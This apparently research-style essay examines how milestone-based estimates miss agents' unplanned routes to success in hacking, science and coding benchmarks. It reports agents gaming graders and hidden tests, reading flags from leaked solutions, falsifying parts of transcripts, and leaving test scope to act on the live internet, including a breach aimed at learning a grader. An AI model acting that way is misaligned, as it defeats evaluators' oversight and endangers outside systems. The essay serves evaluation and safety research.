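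If an agent reaches a dangerous goal after forgetting to submit a result or taking a clever shortcut, the milestone estimate doesn't count that success in either case. But the remedies differ. If most of the 121 runs only failed to report a result, a better check would close most of the gap, such as one that looks for the result in the agent's files or accepts it in any format. If the agents found new strategies, better checks on the planned route wouldn't help.

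### What the test can say about rare successes

The tasks were strictly sequential, which favoured the method because such tasks leave less room for other routes. The average gap of 14 points may therefore be smaller than it would be in ordinary work. But it would be a mistake to apply this average to the tasks that worry safety evaluators, because nine of the ten tasks had order-enforced rates between 20% and 96%.

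When success is that common, a milestone estimate can't be too low by a large factor. The estimate for Freon volume was 55.6%, and a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the true rate could have been at most 1.8 times the estimate. The observed rate was 1.6 times the estimate. An experiment made up of such tasks couldn't reveal an error as large as estimating one in ten thousand when the true rate is one in two hundred.

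Agent script is the only task where a large factor could have appeared, and its observed success rate was 30 times the milestone estimate. But that factor is based on only three successes in a hundred runs, which are compatible with true success rates from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if the milestone estimate of 0.1% were exact, the true factor could be anywhere from 6 to 85.

The experiment also had few long tasks, and none that were both long and hard. Five of the ten tasks had only two milestones. The longest had eight, but it was a simple baseline in which the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result. Its route gap was zero.

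Directly measuring a rare success rate, such as one in a thousand, to within about 30% takes roughly 11,000 runs of the whole task, which is feasible only for tasks that are short and cheap to run.

### A related result with newer models

There seems to be no published replication on newer models. The closest thing is a comparison by Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, a company that makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. They also tested each subtask by itself, and multiplied the success rates to predict how often a model would complete a whole chain. On the 20-subtask chains, the prediction was about 41%, and the models actually succeeded 74% of the time. (This leaves out some chains that no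 model completed.)

Some of this gap probably comes from skipped or merged steps. The grader checks the final answer and the final system state, but checks earlier states only where something later depends on them. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made 14 calls, so many runs can't have carried out every subtask separately.

The comparison isn't a clean test of the milestone method, because the subtask rates don't measure how often an agent passes a milestone once the earlier ones are done. Each subtask tested alone also requires a final answer, and models often fail at that step. In 77% of the failed runs on the 20-subtask chains, the agent brought the system to the correct final state but didn't deliver the answer properly. Multiplying twenty subtask rates counts the risk of this failure twenty times, although an agent working through the chain has to deliver only one final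 answer. That could produce a large gap even if every agent followed the planned route.

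## How often do agents succeed by a route the task's author did not plan?

Højmark and colleagues found that 21% of successful runs left the planned route, but they didn't report what those runs did instead. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, traced hacking runs step by step to see how the agents succeeded. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made 1,435 attempts at 240 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find and submit a hidden string called the flag. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the flags came after a demonstrated exploit, meaning an attack on the target that shows up in the record of the run.

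### From the record of a run to a label

CTF-ABACUS, the system Milner and colleagues built, splits each record into steps, each an action and its result. A judge model assigns every step to a phase of a standard hacking procedure, such as information gathering, vulnerability analysis or exploitation, and identifies the first step that actually exploits the target. The system then finds where the flag first appears. If the target revealed the flag after the exploit, the run counts as a genuine solve. If the target revealed it without a prior exploit, the flag counts as exposed. The remaining flags came from an outside source or first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

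| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| The target, with no exploit beforehand | 151 | 14.3% |
| The agent derived it in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| The agent remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

A solve without a demonstrated exploit can still be legitimate. Human reviewers read all 127 runs in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, and judged that the agent had derived it in 115 of them. For example, an agent might decode a short message without running any code, so no step in the record would show the work.

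Security researchers also relabelled a sample of 92 runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the exposed flags. The second percentage comes from at most thirty runs, so the real error rate could be considerably higher. On very easy challenges, an exploit and a shortcut can look alike even to a human reviewer.

About 42% of the shortcut runs (those with neither a demonstrated exploit nor a derivation) reached the exploitation phase, against 89% of the genuine solves. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because a run needs an exploit to count as genuine. Even among runs with a demonstrated exploit, however, 11% had no step in the exploitation phase, and only 46% had a step in the vulnerability analysis phase. An evaluator who had made both phases milestones would have rejected more than half of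 the genuine solves. In many of the runs with no vulnerability analysis step, the agent probably did analyse the weakness, but in the same step as something else.

CTF-ABACUS doesn't use reference solutions, so it labels a solve genuine whether the agent followed the planned route or broke in through a weakness the task's author never noticed. The share of successes on the planned route could therefore be lower than 72.9%. It could also be higher, since some of the agents that derived the flag may have followed the author's reasoning.

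### What these shares mean for an estimate

If a fraction $u$ of successes come by unplanned routes, a perfect milestone estimate is too low by a factor of $1/(1-u)$.

If the evaluator's only milestone before the flag is a demonstrated exploit, $u$ is 27% across all the challenges, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.4. On Cybench, the benchmark with the lowest share of genuine solves, the factor is 1.6. These errors are modest. An estimate would be too low by a factor of ten only if 90% of successes left the planned route.

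The share of flags recovered through shortcuts depends more on the benchmark than on the model. It is 31% on Cybench but only 8.6% on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges. Whether an agent takes a shortcut also varies between runs at the same challenge. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had some recoveries with a demonstrated exploit and others without one. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models, so checking each challenge once for an obvious leak won't reveal most of the shortcuts.

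Sometimes the agent takes another route because the planned one is unavailable. Milner and colleagues describe two such runs in detail. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target over the network, so it found the organisers' public repository and read the flag in a published solution. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse, so it said the challenge was well known and stated the flag. An agent's tools also affect which routes it can take. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, adding web search to an agent raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

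There doesn't seem to be an easy way to find these runs. Milner and colleagues tried a detector based only on the command that first produced the flag. It picked out 29% of the shortcuts, but also 28% of the genuine solves. The same command can result from careful analysis in one run and luck in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

UK AISI has studied how often agents try shortcuts in its hacking tests. Its definition of cheating, quoted by CyberScoop, includes reaching the goal through an "unintended solution". According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the study tried, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. This is a rate of attempts, closer to $q_j$ than to $q_j s_j$, so it doesn't measure what share of successes were shortcuts. UK AISI reads the transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating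 hasn't inflated the capability results it publishes.

### Different routes that really solve the task

Success through an exposed or remembered flag is weak evidence of an agent's skill. But agents also solve problems properly by routes the author did not plan, and the best numbers on this come from science tasks. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 tasks built from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and has four hours to match the paper's result. A judge model throws out runs in which the agent faked its output or gamed the scoring.

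In 900 runs by ten agents, 32.2% matched the paper's result. The success rate was 37.7% for runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper, and 29.6% for runs that used a different one. The paper's approach worked somewhat better, then, but most agents didn't take it. Since the overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, about 32% of runs must have used the paper's family of methods:

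$$0.32 \times 37.7\% + 0.68 \times 29.6\% \approx 32.2\%.$$

Of the 32% success rate, about 20 percentage points (62% of the successes) come from runs that used a different kind of method from the paper's. Even a perfect estimate of success by the paper's family of methods would have been about 12%, too low by a factor of 2.7.

This may understate how far the agents strayed, because two solutions in the same broad family can still share few steps. Wang and colleagues sorted the successes by what made them work and attributed only 9% to a method aligned with the paper's. In 45.5% of successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into an ordinary prediction task and trained a model on it. The 62% is probably too high for most hacking tasks, though, because many methods can reach a target score, whereas a hacking challenge may have only one weakness.

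A hacking challenge can have several solutions. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 70 challenges that involve attacking AI systems, with ten runs per challenge for all but one of the models. One challenge, called "turtle", had been solved by only 4 of the 69 people who had tried it. Three models solved it, each in one run out of ten, and the paper reports that they exploited three entirely different vulnerabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried at least 15 lines of attack over 30 conversation turns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 41 steps. Llama 4, which solved only seven of the 70 challenges, needed six turns.

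Whether these count as three routes depends on how the evaluator words the milestones. All three models seem to have succeeded by phrasing a request so that it got past the target's safeguards, and they differed most clearly in the wording they used. A milestone such as "the target complies with a request it should refuse" would probably cover all three solutions, but one that describes a particular trick would cover only one. Each success also came from a different model, so the results don't show that any single agent would vary its route from run to run.

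Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, compared agents' runs with experts' written solutions. One challenge was to escape a restricted programming environment that blocks certain commands. The expert's solution had four stages: read the code that does the blocking, find a tool it still allows, prepare a command that gets past the filter, and run it. Claude Sonnet 4 took two stages, first inspecting the environment and then planning and carrying out the escape. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the two solutions equivalent and gave the agent full marks on all six criteria.

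The stage counts of four and two are weak evidence, because language models also wrote the summaries that divided each solution into stages. The agent used the same components as the expert, so it seems to have followed the planned route with some steps combined.

Across the benchmark's 50 challenges, greater similarity to the experts' solutions did not always go with greater success. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro's runs scored higher on similarity. An evaluator who ranked the two models by this score would have put them in the wrong order. The score also covers things like efficiency, so it is only a rough measure of the route.

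### Which kinds of unplanned route break the estimate?

The table separates the routes that make the estimate itself wrong from those where a better check would be enough.

| What the agent does | How often, as a share of successes | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the steps in another order | No count | The estimate, if the milestones require an order |
| Merges several steps into one | No direct count, but 10.9% of flags in CTF-ABACUS came from reasoning that left no visible steps | Only detection |
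| Skips a step | No separate count | The estimate |
| Exploits a different weakness | No count | The estimate, if a milestone names the weakness |
| Uses a new method | About 62% in NatureBench | The estimate, for every milestone specific to the old method |
| Gets the answer without the work | About 16% in CTF-ABACUS | The estimate |

Merged steps are the easiest to deal with. If an agent prepares a command and runs it in a single action, a check that looks for the prepared command between the two steps will find nothing. The evaluator can still infer from the later result that the agent passed the earlier milestone, but this is safe only if the result is impossible without that milestone. Otherwise the evaluator may credit the agent with a step it skipped.

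Shao and colleagues describe a run that shows the difference. The expert who solved the challenge took a hint from its title, read a file of numbers as binary code, and turned the numbers into an image. DeepSeek V3 missed the hint but guessed from the file's layout that it was an image, and produced the image. The run failed later because the agent couldn't scan it. An evaluator who inferred the first milestone from the second would have recorded an insight that the agent never had.

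If the steps don't affect one another, as with the three bugs, the evaluator only needs to drop the order requirement to account for reordering. If they do, the evaluator also needs success rates for the other orders. It isn't clear how common reordering is. In CTF-ABACUS, about a fifth of the phase changes in genuine solves went backwards, for example from exploitation to information gathering. But an agent that goes back for more information may still have reached the milestones in order.

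When an agent succeeds through a weakness other than the intended one, the estimate breaks only if the milestones are too specific. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models that crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These runs would not meet a milestone that requires the agent to identify the intended weakness, but they would meet "the server is down." CAISI uses model reviewers to search transcripts for cheating, and these reviewers can label unintended solutions separately, which would let an evaluator count them.

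An agent that uses a new method, or gets the answer without doing the work, may reach the goal without passing any of the earlier milestones. If so, rewording the milestones or checking them better will not correct the estimate. Both cases affect the estimate in the same way, although an evaluator may want to count only the new method as a success.

### Tasks where success is rare

The evidence does not include the share of successes that skip milestones on tasks with very low success rates. In the earlier example, where a shortcut makes the estimate too low by a factor of 51, 98% of successes take the shortcut. The measured shares are far below that, but they come from tasks that agents often complete. The agents in CTF-ABACUS recovered the flag in about three quarters of the runs that could be assessed, and the agents in NatureBench succeeded in about a third.

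It isn't clear whether unplanned routes account for a larger share of successes as tasks get harder. Success by the planned route becomes rarer, but a hard task's author may also have taken more care to remove shortcuts. In CTF-ABACUS, Cybench had the lowest flag recovery rate (36%) and the largest share of shortcuts. Yet on InterCode-CTF, where agents recovered 79% of the flags, the share of genuine solves was almost as low (64%, against 62% on Cybench).

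The success rate on AIRTBench's hard challenges is closer to the right range. Models succeeded in 1.8% of runs, or about 21 of roughly 1,150. Dawson and colleagues describe the routes for only three of those successes, all on the turtle challenge.

Directly measuring the share of successes that use an unplanned route would be affordable for short challenges. With 30 successes, an evaluator could estimate a share of 50% to within about 18 percentage points. At a success rate of 1%, getting 30 successes takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost at most $9,000 under the $3 limit per attempt that Milner and colleagues used. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 30,000 runs and would cost up to $90,000.

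Even thirty successes would be too few to measure a large error precisely. If 98% of successes leave the planned route, there is a 55% chance that none of the thirty follows it. If none did, the evaluator would know that the milestone estimate is much too low but could not put an upper limit on the error.

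## Should success by an unplanned route count?

If an evaluator counts every success outside the planned route as cheating, the single-path assumption becomes true by definition, and a milestone estimate can't miss successes by other routes. Whether this rule is reasonable depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

One argument for counting only the intended skill is that a test should measure what it was designed to measure. An evaluator sets a hacking challenge to learn whether an agent can exploit weaknesses that it would also meet elsewhere. If the challenge's designer left the flag in a readable file, an agent that opens the file has shown only that it can open files. It would have failed if the flag had been moved, so its success isn't evidence that it could break into a bank's network. Counting such runs also distorts comparisons between models, because one model can overtake another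 just by coming across more badly configured tasks.

The case for counting success by any route starts with the harm, which is the same whichever route is taken. An attacker wants the data or the money, and an autonomous agent pursuing a goal has no reason to follow the reference solution. Finding an unplanned route is also a skill, and it may carry over to new targets better than skill at one kind of attack. Leaving these successes out of an inability argument makes the model look safer than it is.

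Both arguments are right about their own examples, which differ in whether the route, or one like it, would exist outside the test. A flag that the evaluator exposed by mistake would not, but a second weakness in widely used software would. The generic attack that crashed a server in CAISI's tests would also exist outside them, and it should count if the feared harm is a server going down.

The words "or one like it" matter because companies do leave passwords in readable files. The evaluator has to ask how common such routes are. Suppose an agent succeeds whenever a target has an exposed password, and never otherwise. If 20% of test targets have one but only 2% of real targets do, counting the route in full gives an estimated success rate of 20%, which is ten times too high. Leaving the route out gives an estimate of zero.

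Whether an unplanned route should count can also depend on the harm being assessed. An agent that extracts the expected answer from a grader hasn't shown that it can do the work, since in a real job there would be no answer to extract. But if the worry is that an agent might tamper with the systems that supervise it, getting into the grader demonstrates a similar skill.

### Three scores from the same runs

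In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

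| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Part of the spread comes from the scale, because a small change in a model's success rate moves the 50% point a long way if the rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far longer than any of the tasks.

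Each way of counting runs that use a shortcut assumes something about how those runs would have gone without it. Suppose that in 100 runs of a task, an agent succeeds properly 30 times, fails 30 times and cheats by using a known shortcut 40 times. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, discarding them gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. If the evaluator closed the shortcut and the other 60 runs stayed the same, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how the 40 cheating runs turned out. Discarding them gives the correct rate only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. If the agent cheats mainly when it gets stuck, they would have succeeded less often.

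In the examples METR gives, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. A model writing new software for someone wouldn't have these shortcuts, so the runs shouldn't count as successes if the question is whether the model can do long projects. But the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because it counts all of these runs as failures, and the model might have completed some of the tasks without a shortcut.

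Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, rewording the tasks could change the 11.3-hour figure even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

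### A judge that checks the route

In the hacking benchmark *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), success depends on the agent's route as well as the result. Each of the 898 tasks gives the agent real software, a description of a known weakness in it, and an input that triggers the weakness. The agent has two hours to turn the weakness into an attack that captures a flag. A judge model then examines the record of the run, and the run succeeds only if the judge finds that the agent used the intended weakness.

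| Model | Flags captured | Counted as successes | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) |
| All seven models together | 575 | 369 | 206 (36%) |

The rule widens the gap between the two leading models. GPT-5.5 captured 7% fewer flags than Mythos Preview but had 24% fewer successes under the rule.

The judge seems accurate enough for these differences to be real. Two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge running GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In both errors, the Opus judge accepted an attack that used an unrelated weakness. Only the Opus judge graded the Mythos Preview runs, so the count of 157 may be a few too high.

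Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. Real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and agents may already know about flaws in older versions. Requiring agents to exploit one particular flaw also lets researchers compare them on the same problem and helps defenders judge how serious that flaw is.

They nonetheless regard the excluded successes as an important sign of capability. They found from the records that the agent had usually noticed a more powerful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. More rarely, it had decided that the intended flaw would not work and searched for a new one. Most of these routes would pass the test proposed above, because the flaws are in real software. The exceptions rely on flaws that developers have since fixed, which an attacker can use only against systems that nobody has updated.

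The rule causes a bigger problem when the intended weakness can't produce a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that this is true of about 30–40% of the targets. Even a perfect agent would have a success rate of zero on those 270 to 360 tasks, because it could only capture a flag by another route, and the judge would reject the run. An attacker who found that one weakness was useless would look for another. The rule is therefore much better suited to measuring how dangerous a flaw is than whether an agent can break in.

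Some agents may have solved tasks thought to be impossible by using other routes. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites an OpenAI count of 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved, which is at least 70 fewer than the number thought to be impossible. Either the 30–40% estimate is too high, or agents solved some of the supposedly impossible tasks using a different weakness. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the route.

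Agents can also react to a rule about routes. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks took part in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Their apparent aim was to learn how the grader worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had captured their flags. A judge that reads transcripts also needs them to be accurate, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

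### Tests that reject correct solutions

A strict grader can also fail an agent that followed the task description exactly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with automatic tests that come from a human programmer's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

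Only some of these faults concern routes. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution that weren't necessary for a correct fix. For example, one set of tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, which is equally unfair whichever route the agent takes. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

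The 35.5% comes to 49 problems, or about 10% of the full benchmark. The audit covered problems that o3 often failed, where bad tests are more likely, so the percentage doesn't generalize to all 500.

Tests that are too narrow can favour memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a specific parameter that the description didn't call for, so a correct fix without it would have failed. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from information about a later version of the software.

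OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others pass incomplete ones.

### Routes that lead out of the test

An agent may also pursue its goal by acting on real people and systems outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks that included 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

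In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task look unsolvable within the intended scope. But agents also left the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's setup also contributed, because it deliberately allowed internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do and didn't tell the agents to avoid actions against real people.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers on the incident. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, relates it to the old problem of systems finding shortcuts their designers didn't intend: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is troubled that agents keep choosing routes their operators haven't authorised. On either view, an evaluator should expect agents to try such routes again.

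These routes exist outside the test, since the agents were using them there, but their success rate is hard to measure. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An evaluator can't let an attack on a real person continue to see whether it would have worked. AISI has announced tighter controls for its simulated networks, which should keep future agents inside the test but won't restrict an attacker. A success rate from a closed test therefore leaves out these routes, unless the evaluator simulates the people and services that the agent would have approached.

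### Reporting each class of route separately

No single rule suits every purpose, so evaluators should publish a separate rate for each class of route. Readers can then add up the rates that matter to them. ExploitGym reports both flags and successes that used the intended weakness, and CTF-ABACUS separates demonstrated exploits from exposed flags. The table shows what such a report might look like for 1,000 runs of an invented hacking task.

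| Result of the run | Runs | Would the route exist outside the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Success by the planned route | 6 | Yes |
| Success through a different weakness | 9 | Yes |
| Success by reading a flag that the evaluator exposed by mistake | 15 | No |
| Attempt to leave the test, which the evaluator stopped | 20 | Yes, but nobody knows whether it would have worked |
| Failure | 950 | Not applicable |

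Even a perfect milestone estimate would be 0.6%. The rate that matters for a safety case is at least 1.5%, because the nine successes through a different weakness also count. It could be as high as 5%, if the 15 runs that read the exposed flag would have succeeded without it and the 20 stopped attempts would have worked. (These figures ignore sampling error.)

If the safety case holds even at a rate of 5%, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the doubtful cases count. Otherwise, the evaluator can hide the flag properly and repeat the test, or build a simulation in which attempts to leave can run to completion. A defender who only wants to know how dangerous the intended weakness is can use the 0.6% figure from the same table.

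## When can a milestone be treated as unavoidable?

A milestone is unavoidable if no successful run misses it. If $M$ is the event that a run passes such a milestone at some point, every run that reaches the goal is also in $M$, and so

$$P(S) = P(M)\,P(S \mid M) \le P(M).$$

This upper bound covers routes that nobody has listed, because a run on an unlisted route still has to pass the milestone and so counts towards $P(M)$. Suppose the birthday party is in a flat with one entrance, and 52 of the 100 guests come in carrying a box large enough for a cake. At most 52% of the guests can have brought a cake. The host doesn't need to know where the cakes came from, so this bound accounts for the three made by guests' mothers, which the list of baking and buying missed.

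The evaluator can measure $P(M)$ with ordinary runs from the start of the task to the milestone, so the bound requires no prepared states and no assumption about order. If nobody can steal a company's data without first getting into its internal network, and an agent gets in 2% of the time, it can't steal the data more than 2% of the time (ignoring sampling error).

The evaluator must notice every time an agent passes a milestone. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial data analysis, has a model judge which milestones an agent reached. If the agent correctly reached a milestone, the judge may infer that it also passed the earlier ones that milestone depends on. This credits agents for steps that left no trace in the record, but it also hides evidence that a milestone is avoidable, since an agent that skips it and reaches the next one gets credit for both. The judge must also accept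 any method that produces the correct intermediate values, but a route with different intermediate values still looks like a failure to reach the milestones.

### Landmarks

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, have a matching concept called a landmark. *On the Extraction, Ordering, and Usage of Landmarks in Planning* (Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, 2001) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. In the paper's example, block D sits on block C, and the goal requires C to be on block A. Every plan must first take D off C, so "C is clear" is a landmark.

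Any fact that is true at the start is trivially a landmark, and so is the goal, but neither helps an evaluator. The first gives an upper bound of 100%, and the second gives an upper bound of $P(S)$, which is the number the evaluator was trying to find.

Porteous and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof takes an arbitrary planning task and adds another route to the goal, which makes a new fact true along the way. The new fact is a landmark only if the original task has no solution, because otherwise a plan could avoid the added route. A method that always recognised landmarks could therefore also tell whether any task is impossible. An evaluator who wants to prove a milestone unavoidable faces a similar problem, because they have to show that the task is impossible without it.

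Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004) point out in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* that if a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because no plan could leave it out. The same problem arises with records of agents. If an agent has never succeeded, it has no successful run that missed a milestone, however absurd the milestone, so the evaluator can't tell from the record alone which milestones are unavoidable.

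A quick test can prove that some facts are landmarks. The planner deletes every action that could make a given fact true and treats the remaining actions as if they never undo anything. This assumption makes the remaining task easier than it really is, so if the goal still can't be reached, the fact must be a landmark. Otherwise the test proves nothing, and Porteous and colleagues discard the fact to be safe.

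They illustrate the test with a road map. A traveller can get from A to D through E, or by a longer road through B and C. Their program first proposes E as a landmark, because it stops exploring as soon as it finds a way to D, and the shortest way goes through E. The test then deletes every move into E, finds that D is still reachable, and rejects E. An expert's reference solution usually records only one good way to do the task, so an evaluator who takes milestones from it has found candidates but has not yet tested them.

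An evaluator can imitate the second half of the planner's test by blocking every known way to pass a milestone and running the agent again. If the agent succeeds even once, the milestone is avoidable. It could still be avoidable after a hundred failures, because those runs cover at most a hundred of the possible action sequences, while the planner's test covers all of them.

Even a planner's proof applies only to the actions in its model. The list of moves on the road map is complete, but an agent with a terminal and an internet connection can take actions that nobody listed. In the hacking experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 read the flag in the organisers' public repository. A new tool can also turn a landmark into an ordinary milestone.

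### Several steps, one of which every route must take

Sometimes no single step is unavoidable, but every plan must include at least one of several steps. Porteous and colleagues describe a package that has to get from a post office in Los Angeles to one in Boston, with two planes available. The package can travel on either plane but must travel on one of them. Richter, Helmert and Westphal (2008), in *Landmarks Revisited*, call a set of facts a disjunctive landmark if at least one of them must occur in every plan. A disjunctive landmark can also help identify an ordinary landmark, a single fact that must occur in every plan. Here, both planes load at the Los Angeles airport, so the package must pass through it.

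A set of actions with this property is a cut. If one removed all of them, no route would connect the start to the goal. Reliability engineers use the term "cut set" for a set of components whose joint failure brings down the whole system, and an attack fails in the same way if every step in a cut fails. With steps $a_1, \dots, a_r$ in the cut,

$$P(S) \le P(a_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } a_r) \le P(a_1) + \dots + P(a_r),$$

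where $P(a_j)$ is the probability that a run completes step $a_j$. This resembles the union bound for a list of routes, but it limits the whole-task success rate and not just the listed part of it. If the flat has a front door and a back door, the host can count boxes at both. The evaluator still has to make sure that the list of doors is complete, but this is often easier than listing routes, because it doesn't matter what happens before or after a guest comes through a door.

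Multiplying across cuts needs a further condition. Suppose every successful run must cross cut 1, then cut 2, and so on up to cut $m$. Let $h$ stand for everything that has happened in a run by the time it has crossed cut $i-1$, including the files, passwords and plans the agent has. If

$$P(\text{the run crosses cut } i \mid h) \le c_i \quad \text{for every possible } h,$$

then $P(S) \le c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m$. At each cut, at most a share $c_i$ of the remaining runs get across, whatever mix of situations they are in. It would be enough for the average over the agent's real arrivals to stay below $c_i$, but an evaluator who doesn't know all the routes doesn't know that mix either.

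For example, suppose an agent gets into a company's network in 5% of runs. The evaluator then starts it with an ordinary employee's account and finds that it reaches the customer database 2% of the time. The product is 0.1%. But in a fifth of its break-ins the agent obtains an administrator's account, and from there it reaches the database half the time. The true rate is

$$0.05 \times (0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.58\%,$$

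nearly six times the product, although every successful run crossed both cuts. If the evaluator uses the worst arrival state instead, the bound is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. This is correct, but only half of the 5% that the first cut gives by itself.

The arrival states also include some in which the agent has already crossed a later cut. *Strengthening Landmark Heuristics via Hitting Sets*, a paper on planning, gives an example with three actions, any two of which form a cut. Taking any one action therefore crosses two cuts at once. Multiplying the separate rates for those two cuts would count the difficulty of that action twice.

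If the evaluator can't establish the condition, the upper bound on $P(S)$ from several unavoidable milestones is the smallest of their separate pass rates. If an agent passes each of two milestones in 10% of whole-task runs, the bound is 10%, not 1%, because the same runs may pass both. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare this with testing a system that fails only when every component fails. If the failures can depend on one another in any way, testing the components separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system. They can use multiplication in their own certificates because they assume that the condition holds.

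An evaluator who doubts that a milestone is unavoidable can leave it out. The product of the remaining estimates is still an upper bound on the agent's chance of success if those milestones are unavoidable, though it may be much larger. In DeepMind's "Implement paper" task, ten failures at each of four milestones gave a bound below one in 2,700. If only two of the four were unavoidable, the same calculation would give about one in 27, a hundred times higher.

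### A wallet, a set of bugs and a game

Højmark and colleagues think milestones suit a narrow range of tasks, and their best example is DeepMind's Bitcoin wallet task. They find it hard to imagine completing this task without following its milestones (downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address) in that order. For this task, they expect a milestone estimate to be more precise than one from whole-task runs.

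Even here, not every milestone is necessary. Wallet software computes an address from a private key, which is a large random number, and a short program can do the same calculation. An agent could write that program instead of downloading a wallet, unless the task required particular software. Few runs would probably do this, so the estimate may still be accurate. But the unavoidable milestone is "has a private key", which isn't on the list.

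The bug-fixing task from METR's public collection has the opposite structure. If the goal is a program with all its bugs fixed, fixing each bug is unavoidable, but the agent can fix them in different orders. In the earlier example with three bugs, the agent fixes bug A in about 84% of runs, which is a valid upper bound on its whole-task success rate of 60%. The claim that one milestone must come before another is separate and needs its own evidence. Porteous and colleagues proved that deciding whether one fact must come before another is PSPACE-hard too.

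Højmark and colleagues also discuss building a website where people can play hex chess. A developer can choose among many web frameworks and many ways to program the rules. Even if the order were fixed, with the game logic first and the graphics afterwards, later tests would still start from one particular expert's code. The milestones that every working version must pass, such as "the site accepts a legal move", come only after an agent has done most of the work.

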